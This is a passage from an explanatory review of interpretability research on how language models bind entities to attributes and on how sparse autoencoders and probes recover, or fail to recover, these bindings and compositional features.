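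Moving an activation along this direction changed the answer. For Box Z, the first in the list, one step made the model answer "stone", the second object. Steps two to six gave "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat", repeating the third object and skipping the fourth, "coat". Dai and colleagues explain the repeats and gaps by treating order as a continuous line on which each place in the list covers a range. Over the whole dataset, though, the most common answer after three steps was the fourth object. In our prompt, the equivalent would be to move the activation for "Alice" in the question one step along the line and get "London".

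Order of mention differs from token position, since adding filler such as "I will find out that" at the start moves every later word along without changing which box comes first. Places along the direction correlated strongly with order of mention and hardly at all with the length of the filler. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's position test, because if the activation at "Alice" already contains "first", changing its apparent position does not erase that.

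Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction primarily encodes order, not the relation between paired items such as an object and its box. They rewrote the texts so that the objects were no longer in the boxes, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The first object and the first box still had similar positions along the direction, and the correlation between objects and boxes was only slightly weaker than in the original texts. In an ordinary list, matching items by order still gives the right pairs.

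Some evidence suggests that the direction represents more than a count of items. In texts with more objects than boxes, such as three objects in the first box and two in each of the next two, an object was still generally closer along this direction to its own box than to the others. A classifier using only this distance identified related pairs better than one using the other principal components.

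### From the marker to the answer

Dai and colleagues studied only activations in the question, so their work does not show how the model encodes the order in its activations for the text or uses it later. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole process in stories with two characters. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers used 80 stories whose questions the model answered correctly. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but the researchers also studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

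Their central idea is the lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the information that the model may need. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the neighbouring information forward. Answering the question takes two lookbacks:

1. In layers 20–34, the tokens for the characters and containers encode their order of mention.
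2. By layers 33–38, the token for each drink has a copy of its character's and container's order, along with the drink's own order.
3. The final token of the prompt receives the order of the character and container in the question. Matching these to the copies at the drinks retrieves the order of the right drink, such as "second".
4. In layers 52–56, the final token uses "second" to retrieve the word "coffee".

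One of their experiments shows that the final token encodes the answer's position in the order before it encodes the answer itself. Adapted to our prompt, the original text is "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. Where does Bob live?" and the other text is "Bob lives in Rome. Alice lives in Oslo. Where does Bob live?" The researcher copies the final token's activation from the second run into the first. If the activation contains the answer, the model should output "Rome". If it contains "the first city", the model should output "Paris", which is the wrong answer for both texts.

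Copying at layers 34–52 produced the answer that was wrong for both stories, while copying after layer 56 transferred the other story's answer in all 80 cases. Prakash and colleagues found a similar lookback when the text states that one character can see what the other does, which the model needs to update the first character's beliefs.

These experiments used only stories that the model got right, so they explain successful binding but not the errors the model makes without intervention. Each story also has only two characters, so the second item is always the last.

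### Three ways to retrieve a city

Order turns out to be a poor guide in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found two other kinds of information at the final token. For "Where does Alice live?", the three mechanisms are:

- Positional: the final token holds the number of Alice's group, and the model retrieves the city in that group.
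- Lexical: the final token holds "Alice", and the model retrieves the city from the group that contains her name.
- Reflexive: the final token holds a pointer to "Paris" itself, and the model retrieves Paris if it is in the text.

The model needs the reflexive mechanism for questions such as "Who lives in Paris?" These models process text from left to right, so the activation at "Alice" cannot contain anything about the city that comes after it. A lookup that searches the names for one marked "Paris" would therefore fail. But the token "Paris" can store a pointer back to "Alice". When "Paris" appears again in the question, it retrieves this pointer and passes it to the final token.

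On a normal prompt all three mechanisms give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts on which they disagree. With our names and cities in place of their people and foods, one pair is:

- Original: "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in London, Carol lives in Rome, and Dave lives in Oslo. Where does Dave live?"
- Counterfactual: "Bob lives in Paris, Alice lives in Rome, Carol lives in London, and Dave lives in Oslo. Where does Alice live?"

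Researchers copied the final token's activation from the counterfactual run into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The model's new answer depends on what that activation contains.

| Information that controls the answer | Answer to the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Positional: "second group" | London |
| Lexical: "Alice" | Paris |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "Rome" | Rome |
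| None of the copied information | Oslo |

"Rome" is also the correct answer to the counterfactual prompt, so the activation might already contain the answer instead of a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used counterfactual prompts whose answers were missing from the original text, such as one in which Alice lived in Madrid. At the same layer, the model did not answer "Madrid". This is expected if the activation held a pointer, because the pointer would have nothing to point to. One layer later the model did answer "Madrid", so it can name something absent from the text.

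The researchers tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the smaller models, gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it, did all ten tasks. The other seven did at least one of two tasks, one about objects in boxes and the other about musicians at a festival. Most tasks had three items per group, such as the person, genre and instrument in "John performed rock music on the piano".

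With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost by itself when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in gemma-2-2b-it. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one it pointed to, so the signal had spread out instead of disappearing. In the two smaller models, the mechanism steadily weakened in the middle as the number of groups rose from three to 20, but it stayed strong at the ends.

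Longer lists also contain more words, which could have caused the decline. The researchers tested this by padding the shorter lists to the length of the 20-group lists with sentences that mention no entities. The results changed little, so the number of groups was the main cause.

For groups in the middle of the list, the models relied mainly on the other two mechanisms. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its group, as in "Who lives in Paris?", and the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last. When the answer was in the middle of its group, the models used both.

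Experiments that blocked attention supported this division. If the reflexive pointer reaches the question through the repeated word, the model should fail to answer when the question's "Paris" cannot attend to the earlier "Paris". In the corresponding test on gemma-2-2b-it, accuracy fell to 6%. The lexical mechanism doesn't need this step because the name is already in the question. When that name could not attend to any of the earlier entities, accuracy was still 90%.

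The 20% figure comes from prompts in which the mechanisms point to different answers, so it does not mean that models get 80% of ordinary questions about the middle of a list wrong. When the positional mechanism pointed to the same answer as one of the others, gemma-2-2b-it consistently gave that answer. When the lexical or reflexive information pointed to something absent from the text, the model relied on position and tended to answer from a nearby group. This suggests that if these sharper signals fail in an ordinary prompt, the resulting misbinding should confuse neighbours more often than distant entries.

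### How well the combined model predicts the answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula. If the positional, lexical and reflexive information points to groups p, l and r, the score for the item in group i is

score(i) = w·N(i; p, σ(p)²) + a(l)·[i = l] + c(r)·[i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ(p) that varies with the position in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore raises the scores of several neighbouring items, while the other two each raise the score of one item. The weights a and c can differ for each of the 20 groups, so with w and the three numbers that set the width, there are 44 fitted values.

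There are 20³ = 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. For each, the researchers ran 150 interventions and averaged the resulting probability distributions over the 20 possible answers. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages, tuned it on 15% and tested it on the other 15%. Their measure of fit, Jensen–Shannon similarity, is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The table gives averages for gemma-2-2b-it on the music task.

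| Model of the answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but position picks out a single group | 0.85 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.50 |
| Position alone, picking out a single group | 0.44 |

Exact position alone does worse than treating all the groups as equally likely, because it often assigns a high probability to the wrong group. The lexical and reflexive terms are also necessary, but not for every question. Without the reflexive term, similarity falls to 0.69 when the answer is the first item in its group, but only to 0.92 when it is the last. Removing the lexical term reverses the pattern, giving 0.94 for the first item and 0.75 for the last.

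The 95% agreement reported in the paper's abstract measures how closely two average distributions match, over the candidate words only. It is not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts. Tests with another task and with qwen2.5-7b-it gave scores between 0.92 and 0.95. The formula therefore predicts the typical effect of conflicting information well, but these scores do not show whether it could predict a particular mistake on an ordinary prompt.

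The mixture also changes with the amount of text between the groups. When the researchers added filler to the boxes task, the lexical mechanism weakened in gemma-2-2b-it and the positional signal became more diffuse. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

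The experiments so far look for a marker or pointer that connects separate tokens. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that a single token's activation can also describe two entities, with one slot for the current entity and another for the previous one. The vector for "the current entity has trait X" is largely perpendicular to the vector for "the previous entity has trait X", which resembles the scheme with one matrix per object. But the models tested could make only limited use of the previous-entity slot, so finding information there does not show that a model can use it to answer questions.

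### Learning to bind from scratch

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how a binding mechanism develops during training. Pretrained models already have such mechanisms, so they trained a new transformer, with 37.8 million parameters, on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 assignments and a final query. For example, a program might contain the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j" and end with a query for w. The model has to trace w back to 2 and ignore other chains in the same program. The chain it traces can include up to four assignments.

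Learning went through three phases. At first the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. The model then jumped to 56% by favouring numbers on the first two lines, a shortcut that works because long chains often start there. Accuracy began to rise again around training step 14,000 and reached 99%. By the end of training, the model scored above 99.9% on programs it had not seen.

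Wu and colleagues then changed the number at the start of a chain and copied the resulting activations into the original run, one location at a time. In most programs, the number moved along the chain, from the right-hand side of one assignment to the next. But when the answer was on the first line, the model still sent it straight to the end of the prompt in an early layer. The model had kept its old shortcut and used the general method only when the shortcut would fail. This can't be seen from a test score of 99.9%, because both methods give the right answer.

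On the right-hand side of an assignment, the researchers also found 10 directions that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the name of the variable on the left. Exchanging only the number directions between two programs had the predicted effect in 92.17% of cases, and exchanging only the name directions did so in 87.08%. So the activation at "2" in "k = 2" contains both the value and the name k, in parts that can be changed separately. Storing the name with the value is closer to the lexical mechanism than to an order marker.

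### Are the markers variables?

The argument for calling this symbolic is that it resembles how a computer stores variables. Wu and colleagues describe a variable as an address in memory, which the computer looks up the same way whatever value is stored there. Binding IDs are similarly independent of the values they bind. Swapping them moves Paris from Alice to Bob without changing what the model represents about Paris, and IDs taken from sentences about food work in sentences about capitals. Prakash and colleagues compare the lookback to following a pointer in a program. More precisely, "Alice" is the variable and the order marker is the address, since the model goes from Alice to "first" and then from "first" to Paris.

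The markers that language models use to track who has what are less precise than computer addresses, which is one reason to doubt that the models bind variables as a computer does. Two addresses are either the same or different, so address 10 is no easier to confuse with 11 than with 500. But when Feng and Steinhardt placed two binding IDs close together, LLaMA-13b could no longer tell the pairs apart, and in long lists the positional signal spreads over neighbouring groups. An order marker also doesn't encode how two things are related. Dai and colleagues found nearly the same order signal for an apple in a box and an apple merely mentioned in the same sentence as a box. Nor do the models rely on a single marker. They combine position with names and pointers in proportions that depend on the question.

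"Variable" is a good description of how the order markers work for two or three people, but for 20 it implies more precision than they have. The pattern of errors is what we would expect from a code that represents order as a position along a line. Occasional errors would not make the memory any less symbolic, since a computer with a faulty chip still has variables, but this pattern makes noise a less convincing explanation.

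Even clear evidence that networks bind variables would not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who accepted that networks can implement symbols and argued that the explanation would then be in terms of those symbols. Wu and colleagues think their result helps connect the symbolic and connectionist views, because their transformer learned to bind variables without a built-in operation for it. But a description in terms of symbols alone would leave out the shortcut that their model kept and the confusion between neighbours in long lists.

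Most of these tests also don't check whether two names can hold the same value, which is a basic requirement of variables. Gur-Arieh and colleagues never repeated an item within a prompt, so no two people shared a city. Feng and Steinhardt came closer with texts such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." When they swapped the markers, the model swapped the hobbies almost every time, even though both people had the same country. But they never asked the model for the shared country, which was part of the question instead. A stricter test would put Alice and Bob both in Paris, change Alice's marker to move only her to Rome, and then ask where each of them lives.

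## Sparse autoencoders on small transformers whose binding is known

Researchers only partly understand how large language models bind, so when an SAE trained on one has no latent for a pairing, it is hard to tell whether the SAE missed the feature or the model never had it. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* avoids this problem by training a transformer small enough to reverse-engineer, then training SAEs on its activations. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one of the researchers, gives most of the numbers.

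### How the transformer finds the right fact

The transformer has two layers with two attention heads each, activations of 256 numbers, and no feedforward layers. Each prompt lists five to eight facts and ends with a query. With our names, a short version is "Alice lives-in Paris, Bob works-in London, lives-in Alice ?", with the answer "Paris". The query puts the relation before the entity, so the model cannot answer by matching an earlier run of the same words and copying what came next. After training on 16 million prompts, it answered every test prompt correctly.

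The model stores each fact at the comma that follows it. Before layer 0, a linear probe on the comma's activation finds the second entity (Paris) only 1.13% of the time, about chance for 100 possible answers. Layer 0 then adds two things:

- Head 0 writes an address, which contains the first entity and the relation ("Alice" and "lives-in"). Probes read both from this head's output with 100% accuracy.
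- Head 1 writes the payload, "Paris". Probes read it with 100% accuracy from head 1 and 0% from head 0.

Head 0 also collects the entity and relation of the query at the question mark.

The address could have been an arbitrary vector for each pair of entity and relation, as in a lookup table. To check, the write-up's author averaged the addresses of all test facts with the same pair, for each of 1,000 pairs, and compared the averages with a sum:

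address(E, R) ≈ μ + u_E + v_R

Here μ is the same for every fact, u_E depends only on the entity and v_R only on the relation. The sum explains 99.8% of the variance among the 1,000 averages. Averaging removes any differences between facts that share a pair, so individual addresses may fit the formula less closely.

We might expect an attention head's output to be a sum. *Approximation of relation functions and attention mechanisms* (2024) explains that attention returns a weighted average of the vectors it reads. If head 0 gives the entity token one fixed weight and the relation token another, its output is the sum of fixed multiples of their transformed vectors. The weights can in principle change with the words, so the close fit to a sum is still informative.

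Layer 1 finds the fact by taking the dot product of a query vector at the question mark with a key vector at each comma. In both heads, the correct comma had the highest score in every test prompt, with an average lead of more than 100 over the highest-scoring wrong comma. The payload at the correct comma then becomes the answer.

The author also tested the address by causal intervention. When the target fact's address was copied onto the comma of another fact, the distractor, the model's output favoured neither payload clearly, which makes sense because two commas now matched the query. When the author also corrupted the address at the original comma, the model output the distractor's payload. The average gap between the two answers' logits (the scores a model converts to probabilities) went from 24.46 in favour of the target to 24.49 in favour of the distractor. In our example, the model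 would now place Alice in London, although the payloads were unchanged.

These edits replaced whole addresses, so they show that layer 1 uses the address, but not whether it would respond correctly if only the entity part changed. Unlike the order markers in larger models, the address contains "Alice" instead of "first", which makes it more like the lexical mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

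### Why a sum is enough here

Each address is a sum of features, so pooling the addresses would lose which entity was paired with which relation. The transformer keeps the pairing because each comma holds only one fact. The comma's position binds the entity to the relation, and the sum only has to encode which entity and which relation are at that position.

A sum is also good enough for the lookup. Assume that all the entity and relation vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and that μ can be ignored. The query for "Alice" and "lives-in" then has a dot product of 2 with an address that matches both parts, 1 with an address that matches one part, and 0 with an address that matches neither. The right fact therefore has the highest dot product even when other facts in the prompt are about Alice or about where someone lives.

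The payload and the address are both at the comma, so a model whose facts included both "Alice knows Bob" and "Bob knows Alice" would also have to mark which role each name plays. Two heads with different matrices can do this through additive matrix binding, which Wattenberg and Viégas describe. Each name would then have an echo feature.

### What the autoencoders recovered

The researchers trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on the output of head 0 at the commas, where the address is on its own, and on the residual stream after layer 0, where address and payload are together. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep a fixed average number of latents active per activation, here eight. The SAEs explained about 99.9% of the variance in the head output and 99.7% in the residual stream, and the transformer still answered perfectly when it ran on the reconstructions.

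To see whether single latents matched the variables in the circuit, the author used the F1 score. For a latent and a class, such as all facts about Alice, precision is the share of the latent's activations that fall on facts about Alice, and recall is the share of facts about Alice on which it activates. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is 1 only if the latent fires on every fact about Alice and on nothing else. The author took the best latent for each class and averaged the scores over the classes.

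| Place | Variable | Mean best F1 | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of head 0 | Entity | 0.585 | 100% |
| Output of head 0 | Relation | 0.778 | 100% |
| Residual stream | Payload | 0.958 | 100% |
| Residual stream | Entity and relation together | 0.195 | 100% |

If the address is the sum μ + u_E + v_R, its natural dictionary has one latent per entity and one per relation, with μ in the constant offset, and no latent for "Alice lives-in". The SAEs should then not be expected to recover the joint address as clean individual features. The paper's abstract emphasises that they do not, and the 0.195 looks like the clearest failure, but both are consistent with an address that is a sum.

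A perfect set of entity and relation latents would get an F1 score of only about 0.18 on the joint address, slightly below the measured 0.195. This assumes that the 1,000 pairs are equally common and come from 100 entities and 10 relations, as the 100 possible answers suggest. The best latent for "Alice lives-in" is then the one for "Alice". Its recall is 1, but only a tenth of its activations are on "lives-in" facts, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.1 / 1.1. A low joint score is therefore not evidence for or against the SAE, since many worse dictionaries would get a score similar to the perfect one's.

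The entity and relation scores are the fairer test, and the SAE does only moderately well on them. An entity score of 0.585 could come from a latent that fires on every fact about Alice but on even more facts about other people (41% precision), or from one that fires only on facts about Alice but covers just four of her ten relations. The average score does not distinguish between these mistakes. The relation score is also less impressive than it looks next to the entity score. Each relation is ten times as common as each entity, so a latent that is always on would score 0.18 for a relation and only 0.02 for an entity.

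The probes have an easier job than the latents. Researchers train a probe with the right labels, and it can combine every number in the activation, whereas the F1 score asks whether a single latent happens to match. If a probe w works on the reconstruction Dz + c, then

w·(Dz + c) = (Dᵀw)·z + w·c

so a probe on the latents can do exactly the same thing. Since the reconstructions are nearly perfect, the address is almost certainly readable from the latents taken together. What the SAE failed to provide is a short list of latents with clear meanings. The write-up accordingly says that this is not a full case of what Wattenberg and Viégas call dark matter, only a small example of the concern.

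### Why the entity and relation latents were not cleaner

A dictionary with one latent per pair would also describe the addresses, and the SAE's 1,024 latents were enough to cover all 1,000 pairs. That dictionary needs one active latent per address. The dictionary of separate entities and relations needs two, but only 110 latents in total. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) studies this kind of trade-off between the size of a dictionary and the number of entries used per input. It proves that, when the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, removing even one entry from the true dictionary forces some input to use twice as many entries. When the researcher fixes an SAE's size in advance, training does not penalize extra dictionary entries, so it does not favor the smaller dictionary for its size.

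The number of active latents may matter too. The SAE used eight, but two are enough for the address. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that SAEs mix features when this number is too high or too low. Nobody has reported whether that explains the scores here, but training the same SAE with two active latents would test it and take little compute. Superposition is a less likely explanation, because 100 entities, 10 relations and 100 payloads need only about 210 directions and the residual stream has 256 dimensions.

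Another possibility is that an SAE can't learn the true features from activations alone. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a testbed in which each feedforward layer's output is a sparse sum of known vectors. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, recovered those vectors more accurately than an SAE trained on the outputs, with a 52.6% higher average cosine similarity to the true vectors. This supports Apollo Research's view that activations alone don't determine which features a model computes with, but the result is for feedforward layers, which the fact-retrieving transformer doesn't have.

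### Order stored in the strength of a latent

The F1 score treats a latent as either on or off. That is reasonable for the address, where "Alice" is either in the fact or not, but it would miss binding stored in relative strengths. For example, the small transformer in *Order by Scale* has to copy two items in order, and it records that order in their relative magnitudes.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reports training SAEs on this transformer. In one SAE, a single latent tracked how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second, with a correlation of 0.807. For 98% of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. Scaling this single latent made the model swap 49.8% of all its outputs, and 77.8% of those for which the latent was active. Scaling has no effect when the latent is zero, so the two percentages imply that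 it was active on about 64% of prompts.

The intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation alone because it shows that the strength of a latent can control order. The SAE had therefore learned information about order that a list of active latents would omit. But the latent does not fully encode order, since more than a fifth of outputs did not swap even when it was active.

### A concept can be linearly encoded without being linearly readable

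Linear probes did perfectly on the address, but they may not always be able to replace SAEs. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that a network can encode concepts as a linear sum even when no linear probe can recover them.

A simplified version of their example has three concepts in two dimensions, with at most two active at once. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

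- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃, and the probe is trained to detect whether z₁ is above 0.5. In training, concept 1 appears only with concept 2, and concept 2 also appears with concept 3. The probe that fits this data gives 1 for d₁, 0 for d₂ and −1 for d₃, so its output is z₁ − z₃. It makes no mistakes in training, because concepts 1 and 3 never appear together. When they do appear together, it can fail. If z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6, the output is 0.3, and the probe wrongly classifies z₁ as below 0.5. If both strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its accuracy on this new combination is 62.5%.

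Adding the missing combination to the training data would not fix the probe, because no straight line classifies all three pairs correctly. A nonlinear method can easily do so, because the three pairs of concepts fill separate sectors of the plane. The activation's position shows which two concepts are active, and solving two equations in two unknowns then gives their strengths.

The gap between the dimensions needed for linear and nonlinear recovery grows with the number of active concepts. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility and analyse how many dimensions each requires. Using their bound, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a network with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, needs about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A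 typical activation has 4,096 dimensions. Both estimates set unknown constants to 1, so they are only a rough guide to scale.

### Combinations absent from training

An SAE is nonlinear, so it could in principle do better than a probe on new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations for which they knew every concept and direction. During training, the target concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the list, and during testing only with concepts from the other half. They applied the same kind of classifier to the SAE latents and to the raw activations.

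They also tested FISTA, an older algorithm that works out the active concepts afresh for each input. It starts with every concept's strength at zero, then repeatedly adjusts the strengths to reduce the reconstruction error while pushing small strengths back to zero. An SAE's encoder instead learns one fixed function during training and applies it to every input.

FISTA reached about 97% accuracy on the unseen combinations when given the true directions, so the problem is solvable. A version that learned the directions itself reached 88% in a test with 100 concepts, ten active at a time, in 47 dimensions. A linear probe on the raw activations reached 68%, and every type of SAE did worse than the probe. Increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 examples did not close the gap. However, FISTA with learned directions also did poorly with thousands of concepts, worse than the probe.

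The researchers mainly blame the directions the SAEs learned, because recovery hardly improved when they kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The Top-K SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, is an exception, because its encoder was a large part of the problem. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, but only 49% of the latents it activated were correct. With 5,000 concepts, only 3% were correct.

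A separate test with three concepts shows what the error can look like. The researchers gave an SAE a larger encoder, which made its recovery of the training combinations nearly perfect. When concepts 1 and 3 then appeared together for the first time, the SAE encoded every example as one of the training combinations. The SAE misidentified which concepts were present, whereas misbinding means pairing the right concepts incorrectly. An experimenter could still easily mistake this error for misbinding when testing a model on new pairings and using SAE latents to determine what the model represents.

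It is not known how often this happens with real language models. On eight text-classification datasets, a Top-K SAE on Gemma-2-2B averaged 94.6%, probes on the raw activations 95.6%, and FISTA with learned directions 95.8%. The differences are small, and the datasets do not hold out any combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say no public benchmark does so for known concepts in natural language.

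## What adding an adjective does to the active latents of a noun

Adjectives are a simple way to test combinations in ordinary language, because many phrases have a clear meaning. Bolik and colleagues used them to test the union-of-properties hypothesis on real language models. If the hypothesis holds, the signature of "yellow shovel" (its set of active latents) should include the latents of both "yellow" and "shovel", whether or not the model records which thing is yellow.

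### How many latents a noun loses

Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences of phrases. Each sequence starts with a bare noun, as in "This is a shovel", then adds up to five adjectives before it, mostly describing colour, size or condition. They compared the latents active on the noun's tokens. The adjectives can affect these latents because they come before the noun.

If S₀ is the signature of the bare noun and Sₖ is its signature after k adjectives, the lost-latent rate is

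|S₀ \ Sₖ| / |S₀|

where S₀ \ Sₖ contains the latents that are in S₀ but not in Sₖ. Suppose "shovel" has ten active latents, and "yellow" turns off four of them and turns on three others. The rate is then 4/10, or 40%. The three new latents make no difference, so the rate tests only half of the hypothesis. An SAE that ignored "yellow" altogether would have a perfect rate of 0%.

The researchers tested five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. Adding adjectives typically removed between 20% and 60% of the noun's active latents. The share was lower in early layers, while in deep layers a single adjective removed about half. The first adjective usually had the largest effect, and going from one adjective to five raised the share by roughly another 20 percentage points.

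A Top-K SAE cannot pass this test because it keeps a fixed number of latents active, so every new latent replaces an old one. If it keeps 32 active and "yellow" adds ten, ten of the noun's latents must turn off, which is 31%. The GPT-2 Small SAEs were Top-K. The Gemma SAEs use thresholds, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

### A toy model in which the union holds

To find out whether SAEs can satisfy the hypothesis at all, Bolik and colleagues trained some on artificial activations made from known directions. In the smallest version, 10 to 100 features shared 50 dimensions, each independently active 20% of the time. They then gave the SAEs two features separately, followed by their sum. The signature of the sum closely matched the union of the two separate ones, with overlap scores mostly between 0.8 and 1, though narrow SAEs lost some of the expected latents.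 SAEs that were wide enough also did well with up to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, and with directions taken from a real SAE.

SAE training therefore does not rule out the union. But the toy model is built so that the activation for a pair of features is the sum of the activations for each. Nobody has shown that a language model's activation at "shovel" in "yellow shovel" is the activation for "shovel" plus something for "yellow". A high loss rate could mean that the SAE failed to separate a sum, or that the model never computed one.

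### Where the lost latents went

Many of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers. Bolik and colleagues applied the SAE from the layer where a latent was missing to the same phrase's activations in previous layers. In the Gemma models and GPT-2 Small, the share of lost latents that had been active earlier peaked at around 50% to 80% in the middle layers. In Llama it was about 40% throughout. In most of the Gemma models, these latents had usually been active on the noun itself.

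The researchers infer that the model still uses many of the lost latents, but in earlier layers. This is plausible because early activations mostly reflect the word itself, and later layers mix in its context. But a latent can be active without the model using it, and an SAE trained on one layer may mislead when applied to another. A more direct test would be to remove the latents and measure the change in output, as *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) does.

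Bolik and colleagues also looked at the value that the encoder computes for each latent before applying its threshold. A strongly negative value would suggest that the adjective suppresses the latent, while a value near zero means that the latent's direction is no longer prominent. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier had values near zero at the noun. Most of the other Gemma models and Llama showed a similar pattern. In Mistral-7B, almost all of these latents had negative values, and GPT-2 Small showed no clear pattern.

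For SAEs with learned thresholds, "near zero" here means anything between minus the threshold and the threshold. If a latent has a threshold of 2, a drop from 2.1 to 1.9 counts as a loss, but a drop from 10 to 2.1 does not. Some of the lost latents may therefore have barely changed, and some that remained may have weakened considerably.

### Interference and absorption

Adjectives may turn off some of a noun's latents through interference. SAE directions overlap, so adding a direction for "yellow" could lower the value of a "shovel" latent enough to turn it off. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of SAE directions to the noun's activation, scaling each mixture to the same length as the activation. Mixtures with only positive weights sometimes turned off as many latents as real adjectives did. In the Gemma models, this happened mainly in the early and middle layers, whereas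 adjectives turned off more latents in deeper layers. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, mixtures with positive, negative and mixed weights all turned off many latents, although real adjectives had similar effects across all the models. The researchers conclude that interference probably contributes but cannot be the main explanation.

Another candidate is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of the job of a general one. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, give the example of a latent for female names that stops firing on "Lily" because another latent detects that name. Suppose the model represents "Lily" as f + l, where f is the direction for female names, l is the direction for this particular name, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. Separate latents for f and l would both have to fire. A single latent along f + l can do the job alone if the general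 latent stays silent, and the encoder can arrange this by reading the general latent along f − l:

- on "Lily": (f − l)·(f + l) = 1 − 1 = 0
- on another name, f + m: (f − l)·(f + m) = 1

Here m is another name's direction, perpendicular to both f and l. The general latent now activates for every female name except Lily, for which its reading is exactly zero in this idealised case. In the same way, a "yellow shovel" latent could stop the "shovel" latent from activating even though the model still represents a shovel. The near-zero readings in the adjective experiment are therefore compatible with absorption.

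Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause. The Gemma SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the activation from a small initial group of latents alone, as well as from the full set. This favours general latents and reduces absorption. If absorption caused most of the losses, these SAEs should behave differently from the others, but the trends were broadly similar.

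This comparison is weak because the Matryoshka SAEs were all on Gemma models and the other types were all on other models. A difference between SAE types could have cancelled out a difference between models. Cao and colleagues trained Matryoshka and ordinary Top-K SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, which would allow a cleaner comparison. Both types keep a fixed number of latents active, so neither should be expected to reach a loss rate of 0%, but a large gap between them would suggest absorption.

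Absorption is easily confused with feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one general latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 text (data encoded as letters, digits and symbols) that became three latents in a larger SAE, including one for letters and one for digits. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting by training probes to detect a word's first letter from a limited number of latents. For the letter L, two latents worked much better than one, which suggests that the SAE had split the feature between them. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so making the SAE larger does not solve the problem.

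### Why an SAE may prefer "red triangle"

In absorption, a specific feature implies a general one, as "Lily" implies a female name. SAEs can also merge features when neither implies the other, such as "red" and "triangle", because training penalises latent activity but not dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes, where an SAE can replace six separate latents, two of them active at a time, with nine combined latents, only one of them active at a time.

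In a toy experiment, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*) found that SAEs mostly learned combinations of features when the strengths of paired features always matched. The SAEs learned these combinations even more cleanly when the strengths varied independently. When 75% of the examples contained a single feature, more SAEs found the original features, but not reliably. Penalising overlap between latents did not help SAEs find the original features, because the four combined directions are as far apart as the four original ones.

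These toy models make combinations unusually easy to learn, since two pairs of features give only four combinations, the same as the number of original features. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, there would be 10,000 combinations but only 200 separate features, and most combinations would be rare. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the original features in such cases. A dictionary of 16,000 latents, the size of some of the Gemma SAEs, would therefore be unlikely to have one for "yellow shovel". A broader combination such as "coloured tool" would be more plausible.

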